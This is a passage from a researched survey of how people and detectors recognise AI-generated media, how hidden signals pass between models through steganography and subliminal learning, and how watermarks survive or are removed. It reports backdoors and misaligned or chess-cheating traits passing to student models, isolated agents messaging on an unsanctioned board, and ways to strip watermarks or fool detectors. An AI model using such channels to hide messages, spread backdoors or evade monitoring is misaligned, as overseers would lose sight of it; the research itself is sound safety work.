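People who often use language models for writing can be much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 percent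 of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The five who often used language models for writing or editing caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and flagged about 4 percent of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2.

Both groups read the same words, so the four inexperienced readers saw the clues without recognising them. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and also looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Premise 2 therefore fails for most readers but nearly holds for those who know the style well.

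The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, including some paraphrased to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once, but individual readers were less reliable. One reader recognised every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers told o1-pro to make its writing seem more human. Five people are also a small sample, and the giveaway words change from one model to the next.

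Training can help, but studies disagree about what to teach. In *As good as chance*, accuracy averaged 65 percent when people had help such as training with feedback, advice from an AI detector, or exaggerated flaws in the fakes. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues argue that teaching people to look for specific flaws has been largely ineffective, and instead train them to use their overall impression of a face. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the older approach has worked poorly partly because generators now make fewer obvious mistakes, such as a sixth finger. However, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites an experiment in which teaching people about visible flaws improved their accuracy. Both sides may be right about different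 generators, since lessons about flaws stop working once generators stop making those flaws.

### The inpainting study

Inpainting is an edit in which a model fills in a chosen part of a picture, for example to replace one face in a crowd. Most current tools compress and rebuild the whole picture, so the parts outside the edited area also change slightly. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested how much people and programs rely on these accidental changes to spot inpainting. It compared ordinary inpainted pictures with restored versions, which kept the same AI-generated part but had the original pixels everywhere else.

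In one experiment, 153 people from ten countries each judged 20 pictures as real or AI-edited, one at a time and without a time limit. They answered "edited" for 63.8 percent of the ordinary inpainted pictures, 56.2 percent of the inpainted pictures with restored backgrounds and 28.4 percent of the real ones. Restoring the background lowered d′, a measure of how well people distinguished edited pictures from real ones, from 0.92 to 0.73.

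People called 56.2 percent of the restored pictures edited, and the same people called 28.4 percent of real pictures edited. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.73, down from 0.92 before the restoration. At those levels, an observer who favoured neither answer would be right about 64 percent of the time after the restoration and 68 percent before it, so people were mediocre at the task to begin with and became slightly worse. Nebioglu and colleagues describe people as "close to guessing" on the restored pictures because they compare 56.2 percent with 50 percent instead of with 28.4 percent.

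Most of the drop came from faces. Nebioglu and colleagues looked separately at pictures in which the edit was away from the most noticeable part of the scene:

| Pictures | "Edited", ordinary inpainting | "Edited", background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70.6% | 55.1% |
| Street scenes | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 57.9% | 57.3% |

Rebuilding the picture had probably distorted the faces slightly. People are very good at noticing when a face looks wrong, so they were probably catching this side effect of the software as well as the edit itself.

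Rebuilding also weakens fine detail across the whole picture, and software can measure this. Restoring the original pixels reduced the statistical difference from real pictures by a factor of 12 for indoor scenes, but only 1.2 for faces. Both people and detectors did worse after the restoration, but people's performance dropped most where the measured trace changed least. This suggests that people and detectors were mostly using different evidence, although Nebioglu and colleagues argue that both rely on the same trace and lose it together. In the indoor scenes, software could measure a strong trace across the whole background, but it gave people almost no help.

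### Recognising AI is not detecting a signal

A reviewer can be excellent at recognising AI-generated media and still be unable to find hidden signals. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and somebody hides a message in half of them. A reviewer who recognises every AI-generated picture would flag all 1,000, but could only guess which 500 contained the message. Somebody can also hide a message in a real photograph, which the same reviewer would correctly pass as real.

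The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues relied on vocabulary and structure, which a language model produces with or without a watermark. They might well recognise an essay by Claude, but a non-distortionary watermark would give them nothing more to notice. Recognising a file's source can still be a useful hint. Google marks the pictures its tools make, so anyone who recognises that a picture came from them can infer that it probably contains SynthID. They can't tell from this what the payload is, or whether somebody has since hidden a second message in the picture.

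### Influence without noticing

Eight studies of unconscious processing found no sign that unnoticed signals influence people's decisions, but experiments with adversarial perturbations have found small effects. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by bursts of random black and white patterns to interrupt further processing. The researchers had altered the photographs to mislead ten image-recognition networks. They had also given each network an extra layer that blurred its input roughly as the eye does, to make the changes more likely to affect people.

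In one condition, both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the animal that the change pointed to more often than chance. In another condition, one answer was right, and people made more mistakes than when the same change was turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

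Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the changes large enough to see, so these results don't show that people can be influenced by changes they don't notice. The changes were up to 32 steps out of 255 when one answer was right and 40 when both were wrong. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made slightly more errors on the altered pictures (13.5 percent) than on pictures with the change turned upside down (8.9 percent). Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that such strong changes may simply have covered up useful details.

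They then tested weaker changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. Since both versions showed the same thing, the obvious content couldn't settle the answer. The experiments differed in what the two versions were:

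- Both showed a cat. One change made the networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. People might have chosen the first simply because it looked sharper.
- Both showed something else, such as an omelette. One had a change towards "cat", and the other had the same change flipped from left to right. People might have chosen whichever looked more distorted.
- One had a change towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. Distortion alone can't explain why people's choices depended on the question.

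Averaged over the four strengths of change, people chose the predicted picture about 54 percent of the time in the first experiment and 56 percent in the other two. With the weakest change, they chose it 52 percent of the time in the cat-and-truck design. A neural network that had not been used to design the changes made the predicted choice 85.3 percent of the time.

Elsayed and Mozer, who worked on the study, write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. This is some evidence that they were unaware of the influence, but people who report noticing nothing have often perceived something. Many people can see changes as strong as the study's larger ones, and showing two versions side by side may have made even the weakest easier to notice. The study shows that very small changes can bias people who feel they are guessing, but it doesn't establish that the changes were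 below anyone's threshold.

The task was also artificial, because people had to choose which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat, which nobody has to do in everyday life. A weak bias can change a decision only when people have little else to go on. When they saw one altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

Even so, a shift from 50 to 52 percent would add up over millions of close decisions, such as which of two similar products to click on. Veerabadran and colleagues also ask whether a hidden change could make a politician look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, describes the result as a possible early sign that AI could manipulate particular people very precisely. The experiments are far from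 that, since they shifted a large group's average answer by a few points, on a question the participants had no reason to care about.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had misread a picture. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as everyday objects. They had to choose between the network's label and a random one, and they picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. In another, 81 percent of people did better than chance at matching labels to pictures that looked like coloured television static. Many of the pictures were obviously strange, so the results don't show hidden influence. They do show that people can find information in patterns they would normally dismiss as noise, if somebody tells them that it is there. (Veerabadran and colleagues cite later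 work arguing that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on which pictures the experimenters choose.)

More recent work helps explain why the effects on people are so small. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested neural networks that predict human brain activity. Tiny changes to a picture could drastically alter a network's predictions, but a change that worked on one network often failed on another. Most such changes seem to exploit quirks of a particular network that people don't share. Changes designed with networks trained to resist this kind of manipulation carried over better.

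A designer who can record from the brain can do much more. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from a visual area in macaque monkeys, fitted a model to each animal's responses overnight, and used it to alter new pictures. At one recording site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, while altered pictures produced an average of 514. The researchers call the changes nearly imperceptible, based on their own inspection of the pictures. They measured the monkeys' neural activity but not their judgements, so it is unknown whether those judgements changed.

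*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) models individual people's choices and describes images designed to steer particular people's answers, such as whether they see a bird or a monkey. Fitting the model to each person improved its predictions by only about 2 percentage points over a model of the whole group. The images are visibly ambiguous, so they steer people with something they can see.

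This evidence does not suggest that an ordinary watermark affects what people think of a picture. Researchers designed these perturbations to resemble particular objects, at least to a network, whereas an ordinary watermark is not designed to resemble anything. Premise 3 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for most reviews, though not strictly true.

### What tools can add

An amplified difference image subtracts one version of a picture from another and multiplies the result until people can see it. Multiplying by 40, for example, turns a change of 3 steps into 120. Nebioglu and colleagues used such images to show that ordinary inpainting had altered whole pictures. The method needs an unmarked original, which moderators rarely have and which doesn't exist if the watermark was added during generation. It also can't show why the pixels differ, because compression, a watermark and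 a secret message can all look like faint specks.

Reviewers can check a picture's Fourier spectrum without having the original. The spectrum shows how strong the stripes of each width and direction are, so a regularly repeating pattern appears as bright dots. Ordinary inpainting left a grid of these dots, which disappeared when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the background. An irregular pattern generated from a key may leave no dots.

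The equivalent for sound is a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. It can reveal a 17 kHz tone that an older reviewer can't hear, or a watermark that continues through a pause. It is much less useful while someone is speaking. In one comparison, AudioSeal's watermark was 28 decibels weaker than the speech around it. A watermark that weak changes the combined level by at most about a third of a decibel, which nobody would see on a chart whose colours cover 80 decibels or more.

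A reviewer can find invisible characters and look-alike letters in text by listing its character codes, but still has to decide which are legitimate. The list can't reveal a signal in the choice of words.

Automated detectors of AI-generated media can process far more material than people, but a detector that scores well on one test may not score well on another. Nebioglu and colleagues tested two commercial image detectors on equal numbers of real and inpainted pictures. With ordinary inpainting, Hive Moderation was 91 percent accurate and Sightengine 93 percent, but both fell to about 55 percent when the background was restored. Some common editing tools already restore the background, so users can cause this failure by accident.

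Most of the errors were missed edits. Hive detected only 10 percent of the restored pictures, although it rarely flagged real ones. By these figures, a picture that Hive passed as real had only about a 53 percent chance of being real, compared with 50 percent before the test. By contrast, another detector labeled 91 percent of real photographs fake after the researchers compressed and rebuilt them without adding any AI-generated content.

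Detectors also vary widely in how well they identify AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial program, matched the majority vote of their experienced readers. Binoculars, an open-source program, caught at most 7 percent of the o1-pro articles that were written to seem more human. These programs look for signs of AI origin, so like human reviewers, they miss hidden signals that don't affect those signs. Finding a watermark usually requires a detector made for it, and the public can use only some of those.

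People and programs can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. *Is this real?* found that people did better than a machine-learning algorithm on deepfake videos but had trouble with deepfake images. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* cites evidence that people and programs make different errors and that groups with access to a program's predictions can do better. Ivory and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on those predictions.

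Re-encoding means saving a file again in a compressed format such as JPEG or MP3. It can destroy a fragile payload, such as a message in the lowest-order bits, even if nobody has found it, but it doesn't reveal whether the file contained one. A payload designed to survive compression, like the audio messages of Yan and colleagues, will usually remain.

Re-encoding can also weaken the traces that detectors use. Saving pictures as JPEGs at quality 80 lowered Sightengine's accuracy on ordinary inpainting from 93 to 83 percent, and Hive's from 91 to 89 percent. Reviewers who re-encode files should keep the originals and run detectors on those first.

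## Signals that pass from one model to another

Much of what models produce now goes to other models instead of to people. Companies train cheap models on the output of expensive ones, and agents exchange files that no person opens. A pattern that would mean nothing to a human reviewer can change how the receiving model behaves. There are three different kinds of such patterns, and not all of them are secret messages.

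This section distinguishes traces, signals and communication, none of which requires intent. A *trace* is a pattern that a model leaves in its output, whether or not anything responds to it. Ordinary inpainting leaves a grid of dots in a picture's Fourier spectrum. A *signal*, in the narrower sense used here, also changes what the receiving model does. The altered photograph of a vase that a classifier labels a cat contains a signal, although nobody trained the classifier to respond to it. In *communication*, the sender's encoding and the receiver's decoding are also fitted to each other. Google trained SynthID's encoder and decoder together, so they communicate in this sense.

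### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, is old by the standards of the field, but it is still a clear case of two networks learning to communicate without anybody planning it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Training pushes them towards two goals. Their outputs must look real to other networks that learn to spot fakes, and a picture that goes through both networks must come back unchanged. If *x* is a photograph and *y* a map, the penalty for the round trip is

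‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where the bars measure how much two pictures differ.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Many photographs fit the same map, so G cannot recover the right one from the map's visible content alone. But training penalises both networks whenever the photograph comes back wrong. F can lower the penalty by adding the missing detail to the map, as long as the map still looks real, and it learned to do this with a very faint pattern. The penalty does not require the information to be visible, although the designers had hoped that the round trip would make the networks match visible features.

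Chu and colleagues noticed that a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed plain grey there. When they amplified the map's local contrast, fine patterns appeared in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the maps disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it. Smoother noise, which varied little from one pixel to the next, did much less damage. The map therefore stored the photograph mostly in the faint, fine detail that compression discards.

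They also pasted a tree into a photograph of a field, in one place and then another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding either change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the networks had no symbol for "tree" that worked in every map.

G adapted during training as well as F. Chu and colleagues calculated how much they had to alter a map to make G produce a photograph of their choice, and the necessary change got smaller as training went on. G was therefore becoming more responsive to faint patterns while F was learning to produce them. This makes the process communication, rather than F simply exploiting weaknesses in G as an adversarial perturbation exploits a classifier.

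(The description of the pattern as "nearly imperceptible" rests on the researchers' own inspection. A viewer who zoomed in on a flat area of the map might well have seen something.)

### Owls in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) make a *teacher* from a language model by either fine-tuning it, which means training it further, or giving it a standing instruction, such as to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, the researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists, without giving it the instruction.

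*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper. In another experiment the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students also gave harmful answers after learning from a misaligned teacher's worked solutions to maths problems, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

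A person can see every number in the training data but learn nothing about owls from reading them, so the limit is not eyesight or masking. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and found no sign of the traits, and language models could not classify the data reliably either. The instruction slightly shifts how often the teacher picks one number over another, and these shifts add up over thousands of lists. A text watermark works in a similar way, but here the model's starting weights serve as the key because they determine which shifts go with owls.

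This would explain why a student built on a different base model usually learns nothing. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those based on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tested whether a Qwen teacher could pass an ability to count letters to a Nemotron student. The student got 9.5 percent right, no better than before, although the same model reached 80.9 percent when trained on the task directly.

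There are partial exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. It also discusses *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. A filter removes every answer that seems to show the preference, yet the preference can still pass between quite different models. Later work found that the filtered answers still contained subtle hints that people could sometimes recognise, so in this case some of the meaning had probably got through the filter.

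### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. The reason is easiest to see when training minimises the squared difference between their outputs. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ_T, and the matrix *J* describes how small changes in the weights change the output for a given input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. One training step of size η changes the student's weights by Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, and the overlap between the two changes is

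Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the two had started from different weights, *J* would differ between them, and the result would no longer be a square.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits without using any pictures of digits or any of the teacher model's outputs for the ten digit classes.

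The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only one tiny training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. It also does not directly cover the best-known experiment, in which the teacher was only instructed to love owls, because that teacher's weights are identical to the student's.

### What kind of thing gets through

The student model often picks up the teacher's trait imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability after training. A teacher instructed that its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some answer other than the teacher's own gained the most. Guessing the teacher's trait from the largest gain would therefore be right about 25 percent of the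 time, compared with about 3 percent for blind guessing. The data carries information about the trait, but it would be a poor way to send a particular word.

The lists are therefore a signal for a student with the right starting weights, but at best a trace for most other models. The teacher's encoding matches the student's decoding only because both models began as the same network. Nothing adjusted one to fit the other, so the lists are not communication.

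Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits could pass in the same way. In one test, the teacher had learned to reproduce the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have been trained on before. In another, the teacher had a hidden trigger, called a *backdoor*, that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison | Student learned from |
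|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (variance explained) | 92% | 38% | 27% for a simple linear formula | Probabilities |
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model | Text |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a man's name | Probabilities |
| Cheating in a chess game | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model | Probabilities |

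In three of the tests (see the last column), the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, not just the token the teacher wrote. This is a realistic way to train one model on another, but the probabilities do not appear in the text, so anyone checking the text sees much less than the student receives. When the student had only the text, it learned to answer the random-network questions in the right format, but its numbers were no more accurate than always giving the average. The backdoor still passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million lists of numbers instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17 percent.

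Backdoors are a particular problem for testing, because anyone who tried the French-speaking student only on prompts with men's names, or with no names, would have found nothing wrong. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof, and in most tests they used a nonstandard training setup that strengthens transfer.

### Does the student learn a direction?

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed an explanation for teachers that only have an instruction. While a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to push the output towards, say, cats. Blank and colleagues obtained one by running the model on the same prompts with and without the instruction and averaging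 the difference:

v = average of [ h(instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt) ]

where *h* stands for the activations.

On their account, the instruction to love cats acts much like adding *v*. It makes the teacher more likely to mention cats, but because of quirks in that model, it also changes which digits the teacher tends to produce. The filter removes any mention of cats and leaves the digits. A student can learn to produce the same digits by learning something similar to *v*, and the preference for cats comes with it. A different model has different quirks, so training on the digits does not give it the preference for cats.

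The experiments fit this quite well. When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers no longer passed on the trait, but they did pass it on when *v* was added without the instruction. In trained students, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The theory also helps predict which traits will pass. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen never made it name the animal, and subliminal learning failed for the same four.

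Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the numbers depend on meaningless quirks. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. If the teacher's numbers reflected real associations, such as nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They ran only this kind of noise test and caution that it does not prove noise is the main cause of transfer in ordinary models.

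But they disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student acquired a matching one. When they gave the teacher an instruction instead, they found no such match, although the student liked cats just as much. This could be because they looked for a different vector, derived from prompts such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the instruction itself. But they also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from instructed teachers, without specifying its direction. This conflicts with the claim that a single vector accounts for most of the effect. The two teams mostly used different models, so running both sets of tests on the same models would help settle the disagreement.

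Dubiński and colleagues found a limit to the vector theory with more complicated traits. They trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task, and on whole-number inputs it explained 39 percent of the variance, compared with 38 percent for the subliminal student. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained 11 percent and the student 29 percent. The student had therefore learned something that this vector could not reproduce. This does not contradict the animal results of Blank and colleagues, who do not claim that vectors explain everything.

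### Does it depend on LoRA?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. It leaves each matrix of weights W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the *rank* r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the original matrix.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at medium LoRA ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning. If transfer happened only with LoRA, companies that train models in other ways would have little to worry about.

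Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the trait was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. They also found that full fine-tuning had appeared immune because of the amount of data used. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher model, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

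They suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the lists. Fewer adjustable weights, or more lists, make memorising harder, and a simple overall change that resembles the teacher's preference becomes the easier way to fit the data. They reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so their figures show what can happen, not what a typical developer should expect. The figures are still enough to refute the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. They also show that a company that audited a dataset by fully fine-tuning a student on 25,800 examples might see nothing, while a customer who used low-rank LoRA on the same data could still get the trait.

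Two other conflicts concern training. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, produced transfer without one, although Feng and colleagues needed more distinct examples. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report that Llama students whose teachers were given instructions chose the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned their training settings for the model, which may explain the difference.

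Nief and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default standing instruction in place. When asked about animals, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with that instruction and 12.9 percent with no instruction. Feng and colleagues used the default instruction in both training and testing, so their results do not contradict this finding. It is unclear how far the finding applies to the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

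### From numbers to pictures

Also in November, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students only on lists of numbers, using a base model that processes both text and images. When they then showed the students unrelated pictures, the internal representations of 53 of the 56 students had moved towards the teacher's trait. The average shift for animals and colours was small, about 5 percent of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of other things in its category.

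Some of these preferences also appeared in generated images. The image generator Qwen-Image processes prompts with the same base model as the students, so Amjith and colleagues could replace that model with a student. When the student's teacher had a preference for cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours and art styles barely changed.

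They also compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. Both kinds of student made the generator draw more cats, although the effect was weaker for students of cat-haters. When asked in text which animal they loved, students of cat-haters named a cat 39 percent of the time, students of cat-lovers 42 percent, and the original model 8 percent. The students mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's feeling about it. This was not true of every trait in text, since students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely chose it as their favourite colour.

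The result bears on the dispute about steering vectors. These teachers had instructions, and Hadley and Gultepe found no matching vector in that case. Yet when Amjith and colleagues added a student's average change to every token in the original model, the pictures' representations shifted even further than in the student. Amjith and colleagues added a separate vector at each layer of the network, whereas Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector at only one. An instruction may therefore have effects that a vector at a single layer cannot capture, which would support a looser version of the steering-vector theory.

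The transfer from numbers to pictures happened within one base model, and the generator had been trained to use that model's representations, so the result is not evidence that traits can pass between unrelated models.

### Deliberate messages

Subliminal learning doesn't let a sender choose a message or a receiver recover it reliably, and deliberate communication would require both. Two copies of the same model can compute each other's probabilities, as perfectly secure steganography requires, but they would still need a secret key. A model also controls its wording only indirectly, because separate software normally draws each token, though an agent that can run its own programs is less restricted.

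Models that train together deserve more attention than models that only exchange text, because training can adapt them to each other. CycleGAN suggests looking for training objectives that reward one network for passing information to another and also penalise output that looks unusual. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the missing detail, so that the network F would not have to hide it.

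Researchers have begun to evaluate whether language models can pass hidden messages on purpose, and such results need updating as models improve.

Developers can also disrupt a pattern without finding it. JPEG encoding destroyed the photographs that CycleGAN had hidden, and Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers in each list removes the subliminal trait. Starting the student from a different base model usually prevents transfer too. But all these measures assume that somebody controls what passes between the models, and that control can fail. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. This is evidence that a lack of oversight can matter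 more than people's inability to notice a signal.

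## How well watermarks that nobody notices survive

JPEG compression destroyed the photographs that CycleGAN had hidden in its maps, because the two networks hadn't been trained to handle it. Watermark designers expect people to compress, crop and screenshot marked files, so most train their marks to survive such edits. But training can't fully protect a mark that people don't notice, because they also won't notice if it disappears.

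### Why an added mark can always come off

The weakness of post-hoc watermarks, which an encoder adds to finished content, follows from three premises:

1. An unmarked original exists.
2. People can't notice the difference between the original and the marked copy.
3. The detector finds no mark in the original.

If people can't notice a watermark, at least one change they can't notice will remove it, because restoring the original would do so. This is true however the watermark works, so it also applies to watermarks that nobody has invented yet.

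The argument shows that such a change exists, but someone who has only the marked copy may be unable to find it among the enormous number of possible changes. In a picture made of 786,432 numbers, a random change of the same size as the mark would typically cancel only about 1/887 of the mark (887 is roughly the square root of 786,432).

An attacker who wants to remove a watermark from a picture doesn't need to recover the exact original, because any of a huge number of unmarked pictures would do. The attacker can also usually make much larger changes than the watermark did, because designers want a marked copy to look the same as the original side by side, while somebody who posts an altered copy usually needs it only to look normal by itself.

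### What compression leaves behind

Perceptual coding discards what people don't notice, so it can erase a watermark without anyone searching for it. A perfect coder would store all versions of a picture that look alike as the same file. The original and the marked copy would then be identical, and no detector could tell them apart, even with the key.

No compression coder can remove every difference that people cannot notice. People may be unable to tell a pixel value of 200 from 201, but they can tell 200 from 230, so somewhere in between the coder has to store two values that look alike differently. A watermark that moves values across such boundaries can survive. Real coders also remove less than they could. An ordinary JPEG encoder rounds a patch of gravel as finely as a patch of plain sky, although gravel can hide much larger changes. A watermark in the gravel can therefore be stronger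 than the rounding error and still go unnoticed.

A mark survives best in the parts of a signal that coders keep, but people notice those parts, so the mark has to be weak compared with what surrounds it. Marks placed only where people notice nothing are the most fragile. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks in *SoK* and found that after high frequencies were removed, fewer than 60 percent of the bits in many of them could be read correctly, when guessing would get 50 percent right. AudioSeal, whose mark lies mostly at lower frequencies, kept more than 80 percent. As coders get better at predicting what people miss, there will be less room for marks added after the content is generated.

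### A limit on every detector

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a theorem that brings the argument closer to practice. It concerns a marked picture to which somebody has added random noise, either in the pixels or in the shorter list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the picture. They make three assumptions:

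- The distance between the original and the marked copy is at most Δ. To get this distance, square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The network's representation enlarges the mark by at most a factor L. (For noise in the pixels themselves, L is 1.)
- The noise follows a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ in every number.

If a detector wrongly flags a fraction α of unmarked pictures, the share of marked pictures it finds can then be no higher than

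Φ( LΔ/σ − z(1 − α) )

where z and Φ are the functions that convert between proportions and positions on the bell curve. The ratio LΔ/σ is the highest d′ that any detector could reach, even one that knew the original, the marked copy and the key. Nobody can raise it later by cleaning up the noise without knowing the mark, because such processing can lose evidence but can't create it.

| Size of the mark divided by the noise (LΔ/σ) | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
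|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

Noise that strong would spoil the picture, so Zhao and colleagues also proved a result about repairing it. If a program can restore a noisy unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can restore the noisy marked copy to within the same distance of the original, though it will fail more often. At a ratio of 1, a program that fails once in 10,000 tries on the unmarked picture fails at most about 3 times in 100 on the marked one.

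The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Δ combines the changes to all the pixel values, while σ is the noise in each one. If a mark typically changes each of 786,432 values by 2 steps, Δ is about 1,770 steps. To reach a ratio of 1 by adding noise to the pixels, σ would have to be just as large. Pixel values only run from 0 to 255, so that much noise would destroy the picture. The theorem therefore threatens watermarks in practice only if the network's representation shrinks the mark a great deal while keeping the picture. Zhao and colleagues can measure whether this happens for any given picture, but they don't prove it in general.

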